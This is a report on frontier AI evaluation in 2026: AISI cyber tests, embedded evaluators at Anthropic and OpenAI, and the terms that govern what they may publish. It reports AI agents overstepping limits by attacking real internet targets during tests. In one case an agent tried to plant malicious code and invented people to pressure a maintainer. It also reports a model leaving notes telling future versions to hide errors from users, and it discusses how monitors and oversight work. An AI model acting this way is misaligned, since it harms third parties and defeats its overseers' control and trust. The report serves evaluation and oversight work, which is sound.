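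The UK institute, AISI, publishes detailed results on individual models. For example, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, the model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025. The harder kind simulates a whole attack on a network. AISI estimates that one such exercise, which has 32 steps, would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16.

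AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also had not found the model's limit, since performance was still rising when each attempt reached its budget of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview failed a second exercise, based on industrial equipment, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

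In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported on a newer checkpoint of the same model. It finished the first exercise in six of ten attempts, up from three, and the industrial one, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. The improvement on the first exercise is weak evidence by itself. If the two checkpoints were equally good and finished nine of the 20 attempts between them, the newer one would do at least this much better by luck about 18% of the time. The three successes on the industrial exercise are stronger evidence that the model had improved. Both checkpoints had the same name, but anyone who judged the newer one by the older one's failure in April would have underestimated it.

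The May report also shows that AISI is running out of hard enough tests. It estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time an expert needs. In February, AISI calculated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend, but AISI couldn't tell by how much. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens.

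AISI's access to American models is not guaranteed. In September its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which no organisation outside the United States could use. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* called this the first time AISI had been left out of testing before an Anthropic release. Later that month the Trump administration asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

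The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the same month that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). AISI tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers, and the September request showed that a foreign government can interrupt this testing even when AISI and the developer want to continue.

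### Whether release is the right trigger

Critics of tying tests to release argue that such tests come too late, because developers may already have used the model internally for weeks or months. During that time the model could leak secrets, sabotage research, break out of its restrictions or be stolen. A company could also keep its strongest model for its own use indefinitely and never trigger the test.

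The objection is right about harms that a model can cause without having any customers. For example, Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three models, including an internal Anthropic one, had breached real organisations during tests. The meaning of "release" has also become vague. Anthropic supplied Mythos Preview to selected partners but never put it on general sale.

But release is still a sensible trigger for testing whether strangers could misuse a model, because it can extend access from a few thousand employees, whom the developer can identify and dismiss, to millions of people it knows nothing about. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't take them back.

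Evaluators should also test a model earlier, before the developer gives it powerful tools or broad access to internal systems. CAISI has already tested unreleased models, and METR's Frontier Risk Report covered agents in internal use. In November, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research study selected models, including some unreleased ones, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Earlier tests take up the time of a small number of evaluators. Their results also go out of date as training continues, so they can't replace the test before release.

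### Tests that reached real targets

Early testing also involves models whose safeguards are unfinished or switched off, and in 2026 this caused harm outside the laboratory. Misconfigured evaluations of Anthropic, Meta and Google models reached real organisations. According to Anadolu Agency, the Anthropic cases dated back to April and affected three organisations. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, by Kumari, lists a similar incident with Meta's Muse Spark.

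OpenAI disclosed its own case, from a test by Irregular. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*, the models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. GPT-5.6 Sol then exploited a weakness in a real website. OpenAI said the model had believed the site was part of the simulation.

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations on 23 July and later resumed them. The halt evidently didn't extend to AISI, which two days later began a test that included Anthropic's Mythos 5. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times across seven models between 25 and 28 July. In ten runs, an agent acted against real targets on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6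 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to secretly add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour.

AISI had deliberately given the agents live internet access, to match the tools a real attacker would have, and had switched off the filters that block hacking. The runs were not independent, because one agent left account credentials online and agents in later runs found and used them.

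AISI and Anthropic published investigations on 23 October. By Anthropic's count, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the original transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. For AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the test, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in models from other companies. An evaluator therefore can't dismiss an attack as harmless role-play just because the model wrote that nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault in the model.

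### Containment duties

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised three changes before restarting them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring while a test runs, and a review of how it designs tests and the environments they run in. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes and could resume most of its work.

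Two weeks later NIST and two American security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published ten practices for anyone who trains or evaluates capable agents. CISA said they were meant particularly for unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The practices are voluntary, but National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* predicts that they will become the benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably.

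An evaluator's main duty is to assume that the agent will find any gap in the test environment. Telling the agent that it has no internet access is no protection. The evaluator should block every connection except those on a short approved list, route these through a monitored gateway, and rebuild the environment for each run where possible. Rebuilding would also have made it harder for one agent to pass anything to the next through the test system, though not through a public website. The agent must not be able to reach the monitors or their logs, and the evaluator needs a way to stop the agent immediately.

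Developers share these duties when they run tests themselves or commission them. Senior leaders should accept the remaining risk before a training run or evaluation starts. After an incident, the developer should preserve the model's weights and reasoning records, pause similar agents and check whether they did the same. Neither side should restart until it has shown, for instance by replaying the incident, that the new controls would have caught it. Both sides should also notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those it only passed through on the way to another target.

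Tighter containment makes some tests less realistic. An agent without the open internet can't fetch the tools that a real attacker would use, so its score may understate what it can do. Evaluators can copy tools and websites into the closed environment beforehand, but they have to guess which ones the agent will need. A low score from such a test is weaker grounds for release than the same score from an agent that had everything it needed.

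## Evaluators who work inside the companies

A test covers only the model that the developer hands over. An embedded evaluator can also examine how the model was trained, how the company uses it internally and how managers responded when something went wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators. By late November both had announced terms, which differ a good deal.

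### What an evaluator gains by being inside

A test of a model's final version is limited in what it can show, because models can cause harm during internal use and can recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. For example, risk can depend on whether the company's monitors cover every place where agents run.

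Suppose a developer states that none of its models has ever tried to sabotage its work. An outside tester can only build a scenario that invites sabotage and see what the model does. An inside evaluator can examine what the models have already done. They can list every system in which agents run and compare the list with what the monitors cover. They can read the transcripts that the monitors flagged, check how staff dealt with them, and draw a random sample of those that the monitors let through. If a transcript looks suspicious, the training records may show when the behaviour began and whether training rewarded it. A single clear case would disprove the developer's claim, but a clean sample wouldn't prove it, just as 300 clean test runs don't prove a model safe.

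Training records also help an evaluator interpret a good score. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports an example from John Steidley, chief of staff at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour. In his view, when a model is tested for whether it resists shutdown, only someone with the training data and logs can establish whether the developer trained it to do well on that test. If the developer did, a good score is only weak evidence that people could switch the model off in other circumstances.

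Some misbehaviour may be visible mainly in those records. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. A tester who received only the finished model could easily have missed this.

Staff can also tell an evaluator things that aren't in any log. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots.

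Evaluators can get some of this without working inside the company. METR, for example, interviewed key Anthropic employees for its 2025 review. But an embedded evaluator can look for evidence that the company hasn't thought to offer or would prefer not to share.

Apollo goes further and argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo is right about the timing. According to TecnoAndroid, many researchers believe that outsiders stationed at OpenAI could have prevented the incident. This is harder to support, since OpenAI's own staff had more access than any visitor would and didn't prevent it. An outsider would have had to look at the right system at the right time and persuade somebody to stop it.

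### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced models, with embedded evaluators as the first step. He said the evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", The Indian Express reported. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same and that evaluators would have "employee-like access" to its internal systems. Days later OpenAI added that evaluators should have "editorial independence" but that companies should be able to protect sensitive information.

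The promises left most of the practical questions open, as did the White House accord at the end of the month. The accord was a single page that listed independent evaluation as one of four safety measures, with no explanation of how to carry it out.

Evaluators and academics had by then published terms of their own. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, sets out five:

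1. Evaluators should be independent, keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on what they find.
2. Each company should admit several organisations with expertise in different risks, and let them say where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.
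3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter and to publish their evidence. The company may ask for redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, including through the courts, and evaluators should have funding that survives such conclusions.
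5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. This covers systems, data, tools, offices and candid one-to-one conversations with staff. The only exceptions should protect data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

More than 200 researchers had signed the letter by October, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Some signatories lead organisations that do this work, such as Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, so the letter is partly an opening position in a negotiation, although everyone signed in a personal capacity.

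A company could meet all five conditions and still keep important evidence from the public. The third condition permits redactions to protect intellectual property, and details of how a company trains its models can be both a trade secret and the best evidence about a risk. The conditions also don't oblige a company to act on what evaluators find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on development decisions, or if evaluators get too little access or too few resources.

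### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Their access is on a par with that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to the announcement as quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Employees may share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information this way.

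Customer data, material covered by lawyer-client confidentiality, and details of the models' architecture remain off limits. The last exclusion could matter because many safety monitors read a model's chain of thought, and how much a model can work out without writing anything down depends partly on its architecture. METR may therefore have to judge those monitors with less information about the models than it would like.

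METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that it defined beforehand. METR may tell readers about the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

This is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. The broadcaster CNA describes them as follows:

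| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact and evaluators may publicly challenge the redactions | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as in the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, after a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

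CNA doesn't place Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, in any tier. Anthropic had named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator in September. The work included adversarial testing and checking whether models behave as intended, but the two companies had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report its findings. Anthropic was also in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

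Anthropic says an outside evaluator needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish observations without prior restriction. The first tier doesn't meet the last requirement, because SecureBio has to ask for approval to publish. Anthropic describes this restriction as a stage in building a working relationship with a new evaluator. That may be reasonable, but readers should treat SecureBio and METR reports differently, even though both come from Anthropic's outside evaluators.

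Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the scheme look stronger than it is, because a bank can't choose its examiners or send them home, while METR was invited by Anthropic and has no legal power to stay. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure, while "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

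### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It said the four organisations would get access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needed. These resources include source code, intermediate versions of models, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. All four are working on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use.

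Apollo has published the most detail. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), looking for attempts by models to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will assess four claims:

- Training gave the models no incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests and red-teaming don't bring it out.
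- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model could plan subversion without leaving recognisable reasoning in the internal logs, finding none there would be much weaker evidence that it had not tried.

Apollo can query intermediate versions of the models and see relevant code, datasets and training runs, including the rewards and any available reasoning. UA.News reports that this access is limited to agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not merely because the material is unfavourable. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names.

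Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the terms. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. The rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but a true account from a single employee may never appear either.

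METR intends to make two assessments. In the first, it will look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. METR will set its own priorities within that run and sample intermediate versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records. In the second, which the two sides have agreed to only provisionally, it will test the monitors themselves. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had said that evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions.

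Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests to find gaps and possible improvements, ITPro reported. According to Mother Jones, Transluce will have access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

Goodfire's role is the furthest from an independent assessment. Its researchers will analyse the internal workings of models to monitor training runs and fix problems. Their main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but was turned down.

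Goodfire's work may still matter technically, because it would give an outside organisation, Goodfire itself, white-box access to a closed model. Charnock and colleagues had found no public precedent for this. However, Goodfire will use the access mainly to help the developer.

### How the terms compare with the letter

The table compares the announced terms with the evaluators' conditions. It covers only METR's arrangement at Anthropic, because SecureBio has fewer rights and Faculty's rights were unsettled.

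| Condition in the letter | Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | OpenAI and its four assessors, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | Anthropic chose METR, a non-profit that it doesn't own | OpenAI chose all four; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Several evaluators for different risks | METR alone has employee-like access; SecureBio covers chemical and biological weapons in a lower tier | Four organisations, all working on alignment and safeguards |
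| Openness and publication | No veto; redactions only in predefined categories; METR may criticise them | Publication after redaction; Apollo may explain what the redactions do to its conclusions |
| Protection from retaliation | CNA and Infobae mention no specific guarantee | OpenAI may not withhold data from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable, which is a much narrower promise |
| Access like a senior employee's | Close to that of the risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and architecture | Varies: agreed claims and models for Apollo, one training run for METR's first assessment, pre-approved material for Transluce |
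| Candid talks with staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague | OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo and Transluce may speak to |

Anthropic comes closer to the letter's standard for access but still falls short, because the letter makes no exception for architecture or legal privilege. OpenAI has admitted more organisations, but they all study closely related risks, and their separate terms make it hard for readers to know how much each could see.

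### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Many researchers thought that OpenAI's programme fell well short of what Altman had promised. Von Arx told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to have real permission to talk to employees. None of them could read the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee outside the approved list approaches its team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

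OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they are checking.

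Altman promised employee-like access, and an employee doesn't need the company's permission for each conversation with a colleague. Ahmad's defence would be good if OpenAI had promised focused assessments, since an evaluator who wants to know whether one training run encouraged deception may not need the whole company's Slack. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may yet keep the promise.

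Outsiders will still learn something new under the narrower terms. METR's first assessment will cover training, which the Hugging Face investigation left out, and OpenAI can't easily have picked a flattering example if the assessment is of its largest training run.

### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation was the closest OpenAI came to having embedded evaluators before November, and it shows why time on the premises matters. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher went to OpenAI after the incident for a planned two days. The Indian Express reports that the work grew to six days over three visits, and that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have drawn their conclusions from the incomplete set.

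There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they called "significantly worse" than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, or lacked key details. Investigators can catch some of these mistakes by going back to the transcripts, but only when an answer looks suspicious or they have time for random checks. If an agent overlooked an important transcript, the investigators might never have known that it existed.

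OpenAI then redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. They also disclosed that they had worried a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this worry affected their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting.

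That admission is valuable because an evaluator has little to gain by making it. It also shows that a company can influence a report without demanding changes. According to CNBC, METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work, so money from OpenAI doesn't explain the pressure. The investigators felt it because they wanted to keep their access to the company.

### Three dismissals in October

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated "our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed that description and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

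Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident. His job therefore included some communication with evaluators, but this doesn't show what he was free to tell them. After OpenAI announced its four assessors, he wrote that Altman's promise of employee-like access had been an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He knows the arrangements firsthand but is in a dispute with his former employer.

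The public statements don't establish what information the three employees handled, whether they passed any of it to evaluators, whether the third shares the other two's explanation, or whether OpenAI would have punished another employee for the same conduct. Both sides' accounts could be true, since an employee can break a confidentiality policy by telling an evaluator something the evaluator ought to know. The dispute would then be about whether the policy was reasonable and whether OpenAI applied it fairly.

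The dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators whichever account is right, because employees can decide that talking is risky without knowing exactly why their colleagues lost their jobs. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to him and to third parties. His account is secondhand, and nobody has measured how widespread the fear is.

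### Capture, leaks and silence

Embedded evaluators can come to see things as the host company does, because they work beside its staff, use its computers and need its goodwill to return. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. More evaluators would help, particularly if they published their disagreements, because one team would find it harder to soften a conclusion that another had stated plainly. Rotating staff might help too, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

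Capture, narrow access and frightened staff mostly make an evaluator more likely to miss or understate a problem than to invent one. An embedded evaluator's report of a serious problem is therefore strong evidence. A reassuring report deserves less confidence, and how much less depends on what the evaluator could see and whom they could ask. The public can benefit from such work despite these pressures. For example, METR's November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI.

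Companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to their rivals. The Indian Express reported that they have discussed having employees watch embedded teams as they work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure seems reasonable for individuals. If companies applied it to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic, where six of its fewer than 50 full-time staff already work, and OpenAI, which it is preparing to assess. Even a rule for individuals would leave nobody with first-hand knowledge of both companies, making it harder to notice when one has solved a problem the other still has.

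Having employees watch the evaluators would do more damage. Anyone reporting a problem would have to do so in front of a colleague, and Apollo's duty to involve OpenAI when an unapproved employee comes forward could have a similar effect. A company can protect its secrets with less harm to the evidence by binding the evaluators to confidentiality and leaving its staff free to talk to them. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes close to this. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had asked developers to allow private interviews in which staff could raise concerns without first finding out whether the company approved.

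## Who decides what an evaluator may publish

An evaluator with deep access to a company may still tell the public very little, because the contract that grants the access usually also restricts what the evaluator can say. Between May and November 2026, METR published four pieces of work under four different sets of terms, and these show how such restrictions work in practice.

### Six provisions

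Suppose an evaluator tests an unreleased model and finds that it hides its mistakes in about one task in ten. Whether anyone outside the company learns this depends mainly on six provisions in the contract:

- The definition of confidential information. If this covers only the company's code and business plans, the evaluator can publish the finding. If it covers everything the evaluator learns from an unreleased model, the finding itself is confidential.
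- Review for accuracy. The company can point out errors, such as a log that the evaluator has misread, but the evaluator decides what to change.
- An approval right. The company can stop the report by withholding its consent, even if it doesn't dispute the finding.
- A redaction right. The company can remove particular information but can't stop the rest. It might strike out "one task in ten" and leave a sentence saying that the model sometimes hides its mistakes.
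- Delay. A fixed review period gives the company time to check the text. If there is no deadline, the company can sit on the report until the model has been on sale for months.
- The right to say that something is missing. Without it, readers of the shortened report have no reason to suspect that there was ever a figure.

An approval right can mislead the public even if the company rarely blocks a report. If outsiders carry out ten evaluations, four find something worrying, and the company blocks two of those four, the public sees eight reports, of which two are worrying. Readers would put the rate of problems at 25% when it is 40%. If the company could only redact, all ten reports would appear, and the evaluators could at least tell readers which ones were missing important details.

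### What OpenAI's contracts let it stop

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. It called them illustrative, so a particular evaluator's terms may differ.

The publication clause lets evaluators use their own results for research, academic publication and teaching, on three conditions. The use can't be commercial, which would stop an evaluator from selling its analysis to an insurer. It can't disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission. And the evaluator must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause doesn't restrict it to those grounds or set a deadline for its reply, so OpenAI could block a report because it disliked the conclusion, or by not replying.

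The same clause treats non-public models as confidential, along with their outputs and anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using them. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it to the general public by the proposed date of publication, which helps evaluators who publish after the launch. But the definition also covers individual "versions and snapshots", so an early checkpoint stays non-public even after the finished model is released, as does a helpful-only version that customers never receive. OpenAI therefore keeps control over results from some of the versions that evaluators most need. If outside evaluators found something so dangerous that OpenAI cancelled a release, the model would remain non-public and OpenAI could keep the finding confidential.

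A separate confidentiality clause is even wider. It covers any information about OpenAI's business, technology or research that the evaluator obtains, the evaluator's own work, and the terms of the agreement. An evaluator therefore needs OpenAI's permission to publish even results on a model that anyone can buy, and couldn't freely tell readers that OpenAI had to approve the report. The evaluator also promises to use the information only for its work for OpenAI and not to disclose it to others. That would rule out privately warning another developer whose models probably have the same flaw, or a regulator with no legal power to demand the information. The clause exempts information that is already public, that the evaluator already had, or that it properly received from someone else.

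OpenAI also published a set of exceptions that are much more favorable to evaluators. They use different names for the two parties, which suggests that they come from another agreement. Confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they are trade secrets. If OpenAI told an evaluator something about a model in June 2026, it could stay confidential until June 2028, when few people would still be using that model. Researchers may publish non-commercial work without asking for approval if it concerns a version that OpenAI has made generally available. They may also make disclosures that the law or a court requires, though they must try to limit these and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

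METR described a similar division for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It could freely publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public. But its view that OpenAI would probably notice worse misbehaviour rested partly on internal incidents that OpenAI had chosen to share. OpenAI could have prevented METR from publishing that conclusion by keeping such information confidential. METR relied on an informal understanding, which works while both sides want it to but gives an evaluator little protection when a company badly wants to stop a particular finding. METR knew this but still thought the work worthwhile, because the two sides could try out evaluation methods without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

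### Four engagements, four sets of terms

| METR's work in 2026 | What the companies could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, 19 May (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) | They couldn't block the public report, but could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, or withdraw silently | METR published a redaction statement and listed the weaknesses of the terms |
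| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June (OpenAI) | OpenAI had to approve the post and could have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information | OpenAI approved it; METR didn't change its conclusions or tone |
| Misalignment review, 20 October (Anthropic) | Anthropic apparently had a veto | Anthropic didn't use it |
| Assessment of AI's effect on research speed, 5 November (Anthropic) | Anthropic couldn't block the main conclusions about risk, but could redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

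For the Frontier Risk Report, METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could use, and METR wrote the public report. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft to keep them informed and made minor edits after hearing their comments. This was better than asking for their approval. But until a company had agreed to the use of its information, it could leave the exercise without METR telling anyone. If a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked its private report, the public report would have been the same.

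According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the October review questioned the method of Anthropic's risk report but affirmed that the risk was low. Anthropic allowed the criticism to be published, which counts a little in its favour. But a company has much less reason to block a review when the reviewers agree that the risk is low than when they think it is high, so readers can learn little from this case about how Anthropic would use a veto under pressure.

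### The argument over editorial control

While METR was doing this work, evaluators and companies were negotiating the terms for embedded evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks as saying that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Three weeks earlier, Dario Amodei had said that evaluators should be free of editorial control. One person said that Anthropic's position in its talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October.

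Anthropic told Reuters that this was not an accurate description of all its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish. With new evaluators, it said, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

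OpenAI's answer doesn't fit its recent record well. In November 2025 it described reviewing and approving publications as part of its normal process, and in June 2026 it required METR to get approval for the GPT-5.6 Sol post. If redaction was its standard practice by October, OpenAI had adopted it only recently.

A right to redact confidential information can be nearly as strong as a right to approve publication, depending on how confidential information is defined. Under the definition in OpenAI's excerpts, every result from an unreleased model is confidential, so a company that could redact all confidential information could remove all of those results. A contract that Reuters saw likewise allowed a company to bar the publication of confidential information without its consent. Negotiators can't settle the matter just by agreeing that trade secrets deserve protection and findings should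 be public, because the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence about a risk.

On 14 October METR asked developers for timely publication and for openness about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Timely publication matters because a company that has given up its veto could still have much the same effect by taking months over its redactions. The next day Anthropic announced that METR would work in the highest of its three tiers, where Anthropic has no veto. METR's approach to transparency also shaped the terms of its separate November assessment, which allowed it to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing material.

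### The assessment of November 2026

From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Each new model could help build the next one sooner, leaving less time for safety checks. Anthropic supplied scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, staff surveys, records of code and internal documents about research that AI had done by itself. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's description of this access as unprecedented. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, though the two sides had excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

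METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The strongest evidence METR was able to publish came from an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmark results into one score. METR found that the scores of successive models had risen 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The calculation included unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. Anthropic had recently given a figure of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR attributed its higher figure to the newer, unreleased models,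 according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

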